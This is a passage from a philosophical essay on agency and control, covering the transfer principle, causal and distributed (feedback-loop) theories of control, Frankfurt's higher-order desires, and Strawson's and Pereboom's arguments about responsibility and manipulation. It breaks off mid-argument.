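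The hand spasm example that made the transfer principle look obvious has another explanation. The driver's hand would have jerked left whatever she intended, so her success in turning left is an accident. The example shows that her hand must follow her intention for her to control the wheel with it, but it does not show that her intention must follow something else.

The transfer principle also has difficulty with what goes on inside the body. Hume, in a passage the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby discusses in *Agency and Alienation*, remarks that people move a limb by way of muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" that they know almost nothing about. He concludes that these are all they really have the power to move. If we reject this odd conclusion, the driver controls her hand by way of her nerve signals. She has no aim concerning those signals, so on Kelley's theory she does not control them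 under that description. Someone could insist that she does control them, since she can produce them by moving her hand. But the chain of control would then be circular, because she also controls her hand by way of the signals.

Animals are a simpler case. If a frog controls the strike of its tongue, it surely does so without having controlled its aim of catching the fly. Similarly, when a pianist plays the *Moonlight Sonata*, her nervous system automatically generates detailed aims for each finger. A defender of the transfer principle could say that the frog has a lesser kind of control, but she would then be explaining a special kind of control rather than control in general.

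The reductive view can allow for the fact that people sometimes control their intentions. Shepherd suggests treating this control as serving a further intention, like Truman's intention to decide what to do. Following Mele, he thinks that people acquire such an intention in response to uncertainty. A driver who is unsure which road is quicker presumably did not decide to be unsure, so the chain is longer but still ends in a state that she does not control.

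### Where is the agent?

If the driver's desires, beliefs and intentions do all the causing, the driver herself may seem to have nothing left to do. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, reconstructs it as an argument with two premises. The first is that for every action, there is an agent who causes its result. The second is that if the agent causes the result, then events and states in the agent do not cause it. Together these imply that the causal theory is false.

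The second premise is easy to doubt, and Alvin Goldman, for one, denied it. When you reach for a cup, you cause it to end up in your hand, and so does your wanting it. These two claims do not seem to compete. Himmelreich compares different descriptions of a car crash. A physicist can describe the forces and momentum, and a witness can say that the driver sped round a corner because he thought the road was clear. Similarly, the driver's steering of his hands might consist in his intention steering them, so there would be no need for the extra causation by the agent that defenders of agent causation propose.

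Denying the second premise doesn't answer every version of the objection. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, thinks that a causal theory built out of events and states leaves people out, and that adding more mental states doesn't solve this problem. One of her arguments is about things people do intentionally without moving, such as refraining from taking a chocolate, or letting the telephone ring to avoid being disturbed. Many events are going on in and around a woman who refrains, but none of them *is* her refraining. We still explain what she does in much the same way as we explain actions that involve movement. Someone who wants revenge on a producer could spoil his show by drugging the leading performer or by not turning up. In either case, we learn something about her from "because she wanted revenge", and we don't need to look for an event that her desire caused.

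Kelley conjectures that intentional omissions consist partly of mental events such as decisions. Hornsby would presumably reject this conjecture. A defender of the reductive view seems better off giving up the idea that people can control only movements. Staying still can match a plan, and we can ask whether the woman would still have left the chocolate alone if she had been hungrier or the box had been closer. This lets us measure her control without finding an event for every omission. Hornsby could still object that the person plays no part in this explanation.

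David Velleman accepts that the usual causal theory of action leaves something out, but he thinks more psychology can supply it. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he calls this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". It is clearest in cases like an addict who goes to his dealer out of craving, against his better judgement, or a man who says afterwards that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Their motives cause what they do, but they don't seem to participate fully in it.

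Velleman's solution is to ask what an agent does, and then to look for a motive that does the same job:

1. When motives conflict, the agent considers them and adds her weight to one of them.
2. An ordinary desire cannot play this part, because she could step back from that desire too and decide against it.
3. The desire to act in accordance with reasons, or to do what makes sense to her, is different. If she steps back to ask whether it is a good motive, she is already looking for reasons, and so acting on it.
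4. She also cannot lose this desire without losing her capacity to act as an agent. Its work can therefore count as hers.

Suppose the driver wants to take the quick road but would also enjoy the coast road. She is late, so taking the quick road makes more sense to her. Her desire to do what makes sense adds to her desire for the quick road, and together they outweigh the attraction of the coast. Velleman (2014) defends a more general version of this idea in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, arguing that acting for a reason is possible only because action as such has an aim.

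This reply helps the reductive view, since nobody has to control the motive that plays the agent's part. But it is unclear which desire Velleman has in mind. If it is the desire to act for the *best* reasons, someone who no longer cares whether he chooses well has lost it but is still an agent. People may well be unable to lose the desire to act for *some* reason, but that desire doesn't settle whether to take the quick road or the coast, because there is a reason for taking either.

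Velleman may also be describing something more demanding than control in general. On Kelley's theory, a reluctant addict controls buying the drug in one sense, since he aims to buy it and his aim reliably explains his success. But he lacks a more demanding kind of control, because he rejects the desire behind the aim. Similarly, a driver who takes her usual turning home can control the car even if no motive has to settle a conflict.

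Even this more modest position keeps the agent in the explanation. Kelley requires the aim to belong to the agent but leaves open exactly what that involves. Shepherd (2021) has the same requirement in *The Shape of Agency*, so processing in someone's early visual system does not count as control that she exercises. He calls the requirement "shifty" and relies for now on an intuitive understanding of it. He also calls his view "not exactly reductionist". Hornsby may therefore be wrong that these theories leave the agent out, but neither fully explains what makes an aim the agent's own.

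### What a person is able to try

Shepherd and Kelley both explain control partly by what would happen in other circumstances. Philosophers have long tried to explain abilities in a similar way. On the classical version, saying that someone could have acted otherwise means that she would have done so if she had tried or chosen to. In Keith Lehrer's well-known counterexample, Mary has a pathological fear of red sweets because they remind her of drops of blood. If she tried to take one she would succeed, since she would try only if something had relieved her of the fear. The analysis therefore implies that she can take one, but she can't, because she cannot even try.

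Recent versions avoid this result. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose that "John can swim across the river" means that some action is practically available to John such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. Mary's fear leaves her with no suitable action available. David Lewis, in notes published after his death, proposed that someone can do a thing if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that basic action. Mary's fear counts as an obstacle because it would still prevent her from taking a sweet if things were slightly different.

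In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace object that both proposals explain complicated abilities in terms of simple ones, such as being able to try, to decide or to raise an arm, but leave the simple ones unexplained. They accept this in a theory of what the word "can" means. They think that such a theory of what abilities *are* reverses the order of explanation, since the conditional statements are true only because people have the abilities.

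They do not discuss Shepherd or Kelley, but Shepherd's definition seems open to a similar objection. He counts only circumstances in which the agent has the intention *and attempts to carry it out*. If Mary would get the sweet in 98 out of 100 circumstances in which she intended to take it and tried, then by his definition she would have control to degree 0.98 over something she cannot do. Measuring her "hot" control would not help, because that also includes only cases in which she tries.

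Shepherd could reply that the number is meant to measure how well Mary's behaviour would serve the intention if she had it, not whether she could have it. This is consistent, but it means that his measure does not capture everything about what is up to her. The problem affects Kelley's account less, because her modal condition varies the agent's circumstances and aims and does not mention attempts.

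A defender of the reductive view could also deny that an attempt is an action. If the driver's attempt to turn left is just her intention starting to move her hands, then it need not presuppose any ability to act. But the nervous climber's intention also starts to move his hand, by making it tremble. To distinguish his trembling from an attempt, the defender would again have to say that the intention must produce the movement in the right way.

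### Does "the right way" smuggle control back in?

Shepherd's definition of control may be circular because of the phrase "well-selected". He says that, roughly, a set of circumstances is well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of the *control* an agent possesses, which uses the word he is defining.

Kelley's example of the mind-reading doctor shows that the choice of circumstances can matter. If the doctor is present in all 100 circumstances, the man's leg goes up almost every time he intends to kick, and the doctor's tap on the knee is the normal pathway. If the doctor is present in only one, the tap is a rare and deviant pathway. We may prefer the second set because we already believe the man did not control the kick.

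Shepherd has a partial defence. Engineers test a bridge under the loads and wind speeds they care about, but how it performs under them is still a fact. Similarly, someone's success rate across a given set of circumstances is a fact that doesn't depend on any prior idea of control. Different sets suit different questions, and he accepts several measures. But under the definition, whether the man controlled this particular kick depends on which set we use, and the definition doesn't specify one.

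Kelley's account does not depend on choosing a set in quite this way, but it has a similar difficulty with the climber. For readers who deny that he has any control at all, she offers the reply that the explanation of his success must consist of "the right sort of facts" about his body and mind. That would restate the original problem. Her preferred answer, that he has a very small amount of control, is better because we can say why the amount is small. If the climber had aimed to let the rope out slowly, or to wait ten seconds, his trembling would have produced much the same movement. This explains what is wrong with trembling without appealing to control, and it also works for the nervous climber, however often his trembling succeeds.

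It does not work for the doctor, who could carry out whatever kick the man had in mind. The match is reliable and sensitive to what the man intends, but the problem seems to be that someone else is producing it. To exclude this case, we have to say where the agent ends and his surroundings begin, or when he is using something outside him. The reductive view partly explains what control is, but it has more trouble explaining what makes control the agent's own.

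Hornsby prefers to accept openly that her account is circular. In *Agency and Alienation* she says that the right kind of causal connection is the one that exists when someone's arm goes up as an exercise of her capacity to raise it at will. She grants that this will not satisfy anyone who wants to define action in other terms. But her account does not restart the regress, because a person can exercise her capacity to raise her arm without first controlling her trying to raise it.

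A failure to define control would therefore not show that the chain has to continue. The regress would return only if "the right way" required control *over the intention*. The examples of deviant causation give us no reason to think that it does, because the climber and the doctor's patient both have ordinary intentions, and things go wrong only between the intention and the movement.

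## The view that control belongs to an organised whole

When a driver steers round a bend, her intention affects the car, and the car's movement affects what she does next. If it drifts towards the kerb, she sees the drift and corrects it, and the correction changes what she sees. Defenders of the distributed view think control belongs to this whole circuit, so they think it is a mistake to look for the point where control begins or the one part that is really in control.

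### A loop with no one in charge

Suppose a heating system is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees, and the room is at 16. Every ten minutes a thermometer takes a reading, and the heater runs just long enough to halve the gap between the reading and the target. The room warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. Someone briefly opens a window, and the temperature drops to 17.5. The gap is now 2.5 degrees, so the heater next warms the room by 1.25 degrees, to 18.75.

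Now suppose an identical room has a heater on a timer but no thermometer. The timer makes the heater add 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5, halving the amount each time.

| | With a thermometer | On a timer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| First step | 18 | 18 |
| Second step | 19 | 19 |
| Third step | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Window opens | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Fourth step | 18.75 | 17.75 |
| Fifth step | 19.375 | 17.875 |

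The room on the timer will never get above 18, because the remaining amounts add up to only half a degree. The two rooms were at the same temperature until the window opened. But only the system with the thermometer could keep its room near the target when conditions changed, so only that system controlled the temperature.

No single part of it could have done this. The thermometer can't warm anything, and the heater can't detect when the room is warm enough. The gap between the reading and the target controls the heater. That gap depends on the temperature of the room, which depends on what the heater did ten minutes ago. The chain therefore returns to the heater, which the third premise of the original argument ruled out. But this circle is harmless, because the heater's output at noon depends on its output at 11:50, not on itself. Unlike the bag of sugar, control doesn't have to belong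 to one part before it can be passed on, because the system has control through the way its parts affect one another.

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson draws on cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems, to argue that no part of such a system can have one-sided control over the rest. He thinks that even the "governor" of a steam engine has the wrong name, because it is really a sense organ that detects the difference between the engine's actual and preferred speeds and passes this on to the fuel supply or the brake. Its behaviour depends on the other parts and, through them, on its own earlier behaviour. Whether the engine settles down, swings back and forth or runs away depends on the combined effect of every step in the circuit and on how long a signal takes to get round, neither of which the governor controls.

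The heating system shows how much the timing can matter. Suppose it can also cool the room, and that it corrects the whole gap at each step. With up-to-date readings, the temperature goes from 16 to 20 in one step and stays there. With the same thermometer and heater but readings that arrive one step late, the temperature goes to 20, 24, 24, 20, 16, 16 and then 20 again, and it never settles.

Bateson applies the idea to people too. A sober alcoholic often thinks his conscious will ought to be able to command the rest of his personality to stay sober. The first step of Alcoholics Anonymous is admitting that one is powerless over alcohol. Bateson sees this more as correcting a mistake than as surrendering, since the conscious will is only one part of the man and cannot command the whole from outside.

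However, the word "one-sided" makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. Anything that keeps a car or a room near a target has to respond to the car or the room, so a part can lack one-sided control and still have control. The dial also seems special among the parts of the heating system. If we replace the thermometer with another accurate one, the room still goes to 20, but if we turn the dial to 22, the room goes to 22. The dial sets the target, while the other parts determine whether the room reaches it. A defender of the reductive view will say that the driver's intention is like the dial.

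The best reply is that people's aims are part of the circuit. If the driver meets heavy traffic on the quick road, she may give up her plan and take the coast road, so the drive can change the intention that guides it. The heating system, by contrast, cannot reset its own dial. How far this difference supports the distributed view depends on how people guide their movements and govern their desires.

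### The driver who coasts downhill

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it beforehand. Behaviour has a purpose, he says, when adjustments would compensate for forces that interfere with it, and the adjustments have a different explanation from the interference. For instance, an open window explains why a room cooled, but the design of the heating system explains why the heater came on. Frankfurt adds that a mechanism in a person's body can guide a movement, such as the widening of her pupils, without the person guiding it.

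In Frankfurt's best-known example, a car coasts downhill under gravity. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Frankfurt thinks the car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to intervene and could do so effectively.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) defends this idea as a way out of a circle. If control is always something people do, and doing something always requires control, we cannot use either to explain the other. Guidance avoids the problem because someone can be in control of a thing without actively controlling it. Di Nucci accepts that actions have causes and that causal mechanisms may make guidance possible. He denies only that being caused by a mental state with the right content is what makes a movement an action. On this view, we also don't need to explain what it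 means for an intention to cause a movement "in the right way". Davidson's climber did not act when he lost his grip, because he could not correct or stop his trembling.

Readiness to intervene depends on several things together. A driver with excellent intentions is not ready if he is blindfolded or his brakes have failed. So if readiness to intervene is enough for control, it is natural to treat guidance as a feature of an organised whole.

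### Does a person control every breath?

*Agentially Controlled Action* presents ordinary breathing as a counterexample. People usually breathe without intervening. Receptors in the brainstem and near large arteries monitor the blood, mostly its carbon dioxide, and centres in the brainstem adjust the depth and rhythm of the breaths. If this isn't enough, as after a run, the person feels short of breath and starts to breathe deeply on purpose. She can also hold or quicken her breath at other times. She is therefore as ready to intervene in her breathing as the coasting driver is to use his brakes. If that readiness is enough, every breath she takes is an action, yet philosophers commonly use passive breathing as an example of something that is *not* an action, as Di Nucci himself has.

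Someone who defends guidance could accept that every breath is an action, but then people would be acting all night while they slept. And if a woman nearly drowned and lost the ability to override her breathing, her breaths would stop being actions until she regained it, even if her brainstem kept producing them in the same way.

Another reply is that people have only limited control over such movements. Di Nucci points out that nobody can avoid blinking or breathing indefinitely, and Yair Levy says something similar about blinking and swallowing. But nobody can hold an arm in the air indefinitely either, and raising an arm is clearly an action. Some patients who fear swallowing also avoid it for long periods.

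It might help to require that the person be *aware* that she can intervene, but a driver controls a change of gear without usually thinking about what she would do if the lever stuck. If it is enough that she could bring this to mind when necessary, then people are aware in the same way that they can intervene in their breathing. A defender could instead distinguish deliberate from automatic breathing by origin, since deliberate breaths also involve the motor cortex. But this would explain control by what actually causes the movement, which the theory was meant to avoid.

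According to *Agentially Controlled Action*, Frankfurt's driver is not really passive. He has to watch the car's speed and direction to know that he need not brake, and he keeps deciding to leave the controls alone. If he closed his eyes or became absorbed in thinking about an argument he'd had at work, he would no longer control the car, even with his foot above the brake. On this account, control consists of many small things that an agent actually does during a movement.

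This seems only partly right. When the room in the heating example is at exactly 20 degrees, the correction is zero and the heater stays off, but the thermometer still takes readings. If we unplugged the thermometer, the room might stay at 20 for a time, but the system would no longer be controlling its temperature. Similarly, the coasting driver needs to keep watching the road, but his watching does not change the car's movement, so it seems wrong to count it as an intervention in that movement. Control seems to require a working loop, in which information keeps arriving even when no correction follows.

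This also gives the distributed view a sensible account of passive breathing. A loop in the brainstem controls it, but that loop is not the person's own. We then need to know which loops belong to the person. *Agentially Controlled Action* draws on Denis Buehler's suggestion that the brain's executive system exercises the agent's control because it coordinates the other systems, and on Chandra Sripada's suggestion that control traces back to rapid decisions. Either suggestion gives one part a special status again. If decisions do the controlling, we also face Shepherd's question about how an agent controls a decision.

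### Desires about desires

A similar problem arises in theories of autonomy, or self-government, which try to explain when a desire is truly a person's own. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, begins with the fact that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. When a person does want a desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He calls a creature without such volitions a "wanton", and thinks that animals and very young children are wantons.

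Frankfurt compares three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The first hates his addiction and always fights it without success. He wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, so when he acts on the craving, he can say that it moves him against his will. The second is a wanton, who does not care which desire he acts on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to restore his craving if it faded. The craving would move him whatever he wanted, so Frankfurt says that his will is "outside his control". But because he wants the craving to move him, he has made this will his own and takes the drug freely.

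In the third case, Frankfurt separates having a will of one's own from controlling that will. A person can be responsible for acting on a desire he could not have changed, as long as it fits the rest of what he wants. So Frankfurt in effect rejects the transfer principle for moral responsibility.

But a person can also have desires about his second-order desires, and so on. Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to this series, and says that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. He thinks the series can end without being cut off arbitrarily. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If someone asks whether he also wants to have that second-order desire, he can say that the question does not arise.

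In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) prefers to distinguish wanting a thing from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing so. Watson objects to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Including it in the conflict adds another competing desire and doesn't explain why that desire should represent the person. Someone could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails, and saying that he has made a decisive commitment seems only to forbid asking about desires of a still higher order.

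Watson's objection shows that Frankfurt's hierarchy, as it stands, contains a privileged element. When a person's desires conflict, the higher one automatically counts as his, so the theory is not only about harmony between desires, as it seems to be. Watson openly privileges values instead, which is more plausible because a person's values are his view of what is worth doing. But people can throw themselves into something they don't think best, such as a night out before an exam, without feeling that a foreign force has taken them over.

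Another way to stop the series is to weaken Frankfurt's requirement. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, reads the hierarchy as a theory of what it is to act at all, and replaces actual endorsement of a desire with a *disposition* to endorse it, so a person does not need infinitely many endorsements. By itself, however, this condition brings back the problem of breathing. Most people would endorse the way they breathe if asked, but that does not make each breath an action.

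### Wholeheartedness, coherence and plans

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). A man who adds up a column of figures may check his answer, and then check the check. If he stops because he is confident that further checks would give the same result, stopping is not arbitrary. Similarly, a person can commit himself to a desire without checking at every higher level, if he sees no reason to expect that he would change his mind. This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes one decision settle which desires are the person's own, so it matters whether he controls that decision.

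In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied less on decisions than he had before. He said that a person is wholehearted when he is satisfied with his desire, meaning that he has no tendency to try to change how things stand. This satisfaction is a condition of his entire mind and does not require any further attitude. This version does spread authority across the mind, because a desire belongs to the person when nothing else in him tends to dislodge it. But exhaustion can have the same effect. A man who has stopped fighting his addiction because he is too depressed to care might also have no tendency to change anything.

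Laura Ekstrom's coherence theory of autonomy requires more than a lack of resistance. Ekstrom uses "preference" for a person's desire about which desire should move them, formed by considering what is good. A person's character consists of their preferences and what they accept as true. A preference is authorised as the person's own when it coheres with the rest of this system. Roughly, this means that the system gives them a reply to any reason for a competing preference. Suppose a woman prefers to act on her desire to practise the cello rather than on her desire to watch television. She also believes that she plays best when she practises daily, wants to join an orchestra and admires people who stick at things. Her preference is well supported, and she is likely to keep it, defend it and feel comfortable acting on it. An isolated craving to give up music would have no such support.

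Authority does seem to be spread among the agent's preferences here, since none of them counts as hers simply because of its level. But a desire can only enter the system if she formed it by evaluating what is good. Ekstrom therefore gives the agent's capacity for evaluation a special place, and a fleeting wish would not qualify even if it happened to fit everything else. Sudden changes of heart are also hard to explain in terms of coherence. If a lifelong accountant falls in love with the sea and leaves to become a sailor, the new preference may be the one that is most truly his, even if it clashes with most of his character.

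Michael Bratman finds the connection in plans. A person may have a policy about which of his desires to give weight to as reasons. A man who is prone to resentment, for example, might have a policy of not treating his desire for revenge as a reason for anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks that such "self-governing policies" can speak for the agent because they help to establish and support his identity over time. The man's policy this year shapes what he does next year, when he will remember adopting it. He can also reconsider the policy, so it need not be a fixed starting point.

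These policies resemble Reid's fixed purposes, but Bratman does not need the man to have caused them by a special power. A policy has authority because it helps hold a life together, not merely because it ranks above a desire, and in that sense its authority comes from the whole. The policies are still privileged, since when a man acts on his resentment and breaks his policy, the policy, not the resentment, represents where he stands. I would not call this privilege hidden, because Bratman explains where it comes from. He explains spontaneous action less well. A woman who drops everything to help a stranger may be acting on no policy, and may even be breaking one, yet her action seems fully hers.

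Mele doubts that we need to find an attitude that plays the agent's part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that agents deliberate and decide but desires do not, so a desire plays the agent's part at best metaphorically. Someone who acts on a desire he rejects still takes part in what he does, though in a defective way. If Mele is right, these theories of autonomy, like Velleman's, describe an especially good kind of self-government rather than control in general.

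### Where the whole ends

If control belongs to a whole, we need to know what the whole includes. Bateson describes a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the cut the last one left, so the circuit runs from the tree through his eyes, brain, muscles and axe, and back to the tree. He also thinks it is nonsensical to ask whether a blind man's self begins at the tip of his stick, at the handle or somewhere in between. He reasons that the stick carries information to the man, so a line drawn across it would cut the circuit that guides his walking.

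This suggests a reasonable test. A thing belongs to the circuit if it both affects the rest and is affected by it. The tree passes, but the cold air outside the heated room does not, because the heater barely affects the weather. The circuit's boundary also depends on what we want to explain. Bateson accepts this, and allows for circuits inside the brain, circuits that include the body, and circuits that include the person's surroundings.

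We can use the test to identify which system regulates the cut in the tree, but not which part of that system is the woodcutter. We do not usually say that the tree helps to control its own felling. The obvious difference is that the man aims to bring the tree down, but if that is why we say he has control, the aim has a special role after all. The same problem arises with Kelley's mind-reading doctor. He and his patient together form a system that reliably produces the kicks the patient intends, but the patient still does not control them.

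### Why a thermostat is not an agent

A heating system with a thermostat controls a room's temperature, but it isn't an agent. Its simplicity can't fully explain why, because a spider is also simple and is an agent of some kind. Frankfurt used the spider as an example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as directly controlling the movements of its legs when it walks across a table. It presumably does this without second-order volitions or policies. Pacherie (2026) warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency.

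Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues make a more modest proposal. On their account of minimal agency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. A thermostat has a goal only in the sense that somebody set the dial to 20, and it isn't harmed if the room gets cold. A spider that loses control of its legs will starve to death. Its goals depend on how its body keeps itself alive, so they come from the organised whole and no one has to set them from outside.

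This is the distributed view's best answer to the question about the dial. It works less well for people, who often control things that have nothing to do with staying alive, or that endanger their lives. Someone on hunger strike, for example, strictly controls what she eats. Defenders of the distributed view then have to explain how her political aims became her own, and they will probably appeal to how those aims fit with her other values and plans.

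### A coherent self and a coherent implant

That appeal is hardest to defend when the whole set came from outside the person. A surgeon could secretly replace a woman's desires, values and policies overnight with a new set. She would wake up wholehearted about all of them. They would fit together better than her old ones and include policies for the rest of her life. Coherence theories of knowledge, such as the one Laurence BonJour used to defend, have a similar difficulty, because a well-made story can be consistent without being true.

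Frankfurt would accept the result. He says it is coherent for someone else to be responsible for a person's having a free will. If another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, Frankfurt thinks both may be *fully* responsible for his taking the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

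Bratman's theory does better on the first morning. The woman's new policies do not continue her earlier plans, and she did not adopt them by reconsidering those plans, so they have not yet held any part of her life together. But after twenty years they will have done so. If their authority comes entirely from holding her life together, they should gradually become hers, and it would no longer matter how she got them.

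A defender could also ask whether the new set of values can correct itself. If the woman's values would stay the same whatever she learned, they are like the heater on the timer, which could not adjust when somebody opened a window. If she can notice that a value leads her to hurt people and then revise it, she has something closer to a loop. This difference explains why rigid indoctrination seems worse than persuasion, but it does not distinguish an implanted self from an ordinary one, because a skilful surgeon could also install the capacity for revision.

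The remaining difference is how the change took place. People ordinarily get new values a few at a time, and they can use the values they already have to resist the new ones. The surgeon gave the woman no such opportunity. A small child learning to share her toys has a little opportunity to resist, but she had no values with which to resist her very first ones.

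## Whether the source of control must itself be controlled

A child can't choose her first values, because she would need other values to choose them by. If the transfer principle is true, values she never controlled can't give her control, even as an adult, over the actions they lead to or any later values she adopts because of them. Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility starts from this kind of thought.

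### Strawson's demand

Yeomans sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. The clearest cases of free action are those in which people act for reasons.
2. What a person does for reasons depends on how she is, mentally speaking, which includes what she wants and believes.
3. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be responsible for how she is, mentally speaking.
4. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously and explicitly chosen to be that way.
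5. She could only have made this choice on the basis of some principles about what sort of person to be.
6. To be responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those principles too, and for that she would have needed further principles.
7. True responsibility would therefore require her to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.

Suppose the driver takes the quick road because she hates keeping people waiting. She used to be late for everything, but in her twenties she trained herself to be punctual because she wanted her colleagues' respect. Strawson can accept that she changed herself, but he argues that she did it with a character she already had. If we ask how she came to care about respect, we eventually reach something she did not choose.

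The argument does not assume that earlier events made her decision inevitable. According to Yeomans, Strawson thinks that the decision was random to the extent that her reasons did not determine it, and that randomness would not make her responsible for it. Followers of Reid deny that the decision must be either determined or random, because they think the agent herself can settle what she decides.

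Yeomans also notices that "acting for reasons" seems to change meaning between the first and second steps of Strawson's argument. The first step is attractive if the phrase means thoughtful, reasoned action. In the second step, it covers any action that comes from a belief and a desire, including an addict's purchase of a drug, which is not a good example of freedom. But Strawson could repair this by starting from thoughtful action alone, since that also depends on what the person believes and cares about.

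Step 3, which applies the transfer principle to responsibility, is a more promising step to question. (Step 4 adds that the person must control her character by explicitly choosing it. She might instead have corrected it gradually, but we could still ask what she used to correct it.) Strawson needs a reason for us to accept step 3, and stories about manipulation seem to provide one.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

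Derk Pereboom tells four stories in which Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons, and does so. Buckareff (2025) explains in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that in all four, Plum meets the conditions that various philosophers have thought sufficient for freedom. He acts in character and under no constraint. He wants to act on the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt requires. He responds to reasons, and can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. The stories differ in how he came to reason as he does.

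| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just before he starts deliberating, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. Without this he would not have killed White |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | Rigorous training at home and in his community had the same effect |
| 4 | He is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything |

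Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. He argues that no difference between one case and the next could explain why Plum would become responsible, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Other people manipulate Plum in Case 1 and nobody does in Case 4, but Pereboom says this difference doesn't matter, because Plum would be just as blameless if the manipulation came from a machine that had formed by chance.

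In Pereboom's view, Plum is not responsible in any of these cases because factors beyond his control determine his decision. If this explanation is right, it supports something like the transfer principle. Plum has all the abilities we normally look for but lacks control over where his decision came from.

Critics can resist the argument in two ways. A "hard-line" reply is to accept that Plum is responsible even in Case 1. Frankfurt's view of the man whom someone else turned into a willing addict suggests this reply. A "soft-line" reply is to look for a relevant difference between the cases.

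### Does the button break the process?

Buckareff defends a soft-line reply to Case 1. He argues that Plum doesn't decide to kill White, freely or otherwise, because the neuroscientists have taken over the process that would have been Plum's decision.

Buckareff compares Plum with a man in Christopher Peacocke's example. A neurophysiologist reads the man's intentions and chooses to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intends, but only because somebody else decides that it will. John Bishop calls this "heteromesial" causal deviance, because the route from intention to behaviour passes through another agent's intentional actions. Kelley's mind-reading doctor is a similar case. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists intervene to guarantee that he decides the way they want. Although the process begins with Plum's own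 intention, Buckareff thinks that the neuroscientists guide it from there.

He adds that introducing a new causal power can change the kind of process taking place. If someone swallows poison and a doctor gives her an antidote, the poisoning becomes a failed attempt. The neuroscientists similarly turn what would have been Plum's decision into an exercise of their own control. Determinism introduces no new causal power. In Case 4 Plum guides his own deliberation, and the only addition is that each step makes the next inevitable. Buckareff also thinks that Plum would lack agency in Case 1 even if the button only made the murder more likely.

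Outside influences don't always take over in this way. A device that replaced damaged tissue in Plum's brain could help him make decisions without making them for him. Pereboom himself mentions that news of the home team's defeat can make a fan more selfish for a while without undermining his agency. Buckareff replies that the fan is responding to something in his surroundings, and that nobody is using the news to guarantee a particular decision.

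If Buckareff is right, Case 1 resembles the hand spasm in the original example. Something goes wrong in the process by which the person acts, so we do not need the transfer principle to explain why he lacks control.

Pereboom's case differs from Peacocke's example, however. Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces the movement himself and could refuse. Pereboom's neuroscientists press their button before Plum starts to deliberate, and Plum then weighs his own reasons, though more selfishly than usual. A drug that made a man selfish for an hour might excuse what he did, but it would be odd to say he made no decisions in that time. Pereboom's undesigned machine is also awkward for Buckareff, who counts a device as an intruder if it carries out its designer's intentions, because this machine isn't carrying out anyone's intentions.

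Nobody interferes with Plum's deliberation in Case 2. Buckareff leaves Cases 2 and 3 open and allows that Pereboom could restart the argument from Case 2, though he suspects most of the argument's force comes from Case 1. The argument does seem weaker without Case 1, but many people would still hesitate to blame a man scientists had built to be selfish. To answer Pereboom fully, we need to know whether someone's history can deprive him of control even if his capacities now work properly.

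### A mechanism of one's own

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that moral responsibility requires what they call guidance control. A person has it when her action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. Keeling's *Controlling our Reasons* illustrates responsiveness with someone who buys romesco sauce because she has run out, and who wouldn't buy any if she had plenty. If she bought and hoarded the sauce whether or not she needed it, her behaviour would look like a compulsion.

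Guidance control does not require that things could have turned out differently. Suppose a learner driver steers correctly round a corner while her instructor sits ready to take over if she makes a mistake. The car would have gone round the corner either way, but the learner still controls the driving. Hieronymi (2011) explains in *Making a Difference* that Fischer distinguishes this from "regulative" control, the power to choose among open futures. Fischer suspects that determinism would rule out regulative control, but he doesn't think responsibility needs it.

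This theory is incompatible with an unrestricted transfer principle. The shopper's way of deciding can respond to reasons even though she never controlled whether it would. But Pereboom stipulates that Plum responds to reasons in the same way. To deny that Plum is responsible, Fischer and Ravizza have to say that the mechanism behind his decision is not his own.

Keeling describes the mechanism as one that people "take ownership of". If taking ownership is an action, the regress may return:

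1. A mechanism gives a person control only if she has taken ownership of it.
2. Taking ownership makes this difference only if she controls it.
3. She controls it only if it comes from a mechanism that she already owns.
4. She must therefore have taken ownership of that mechanism too, and so on.

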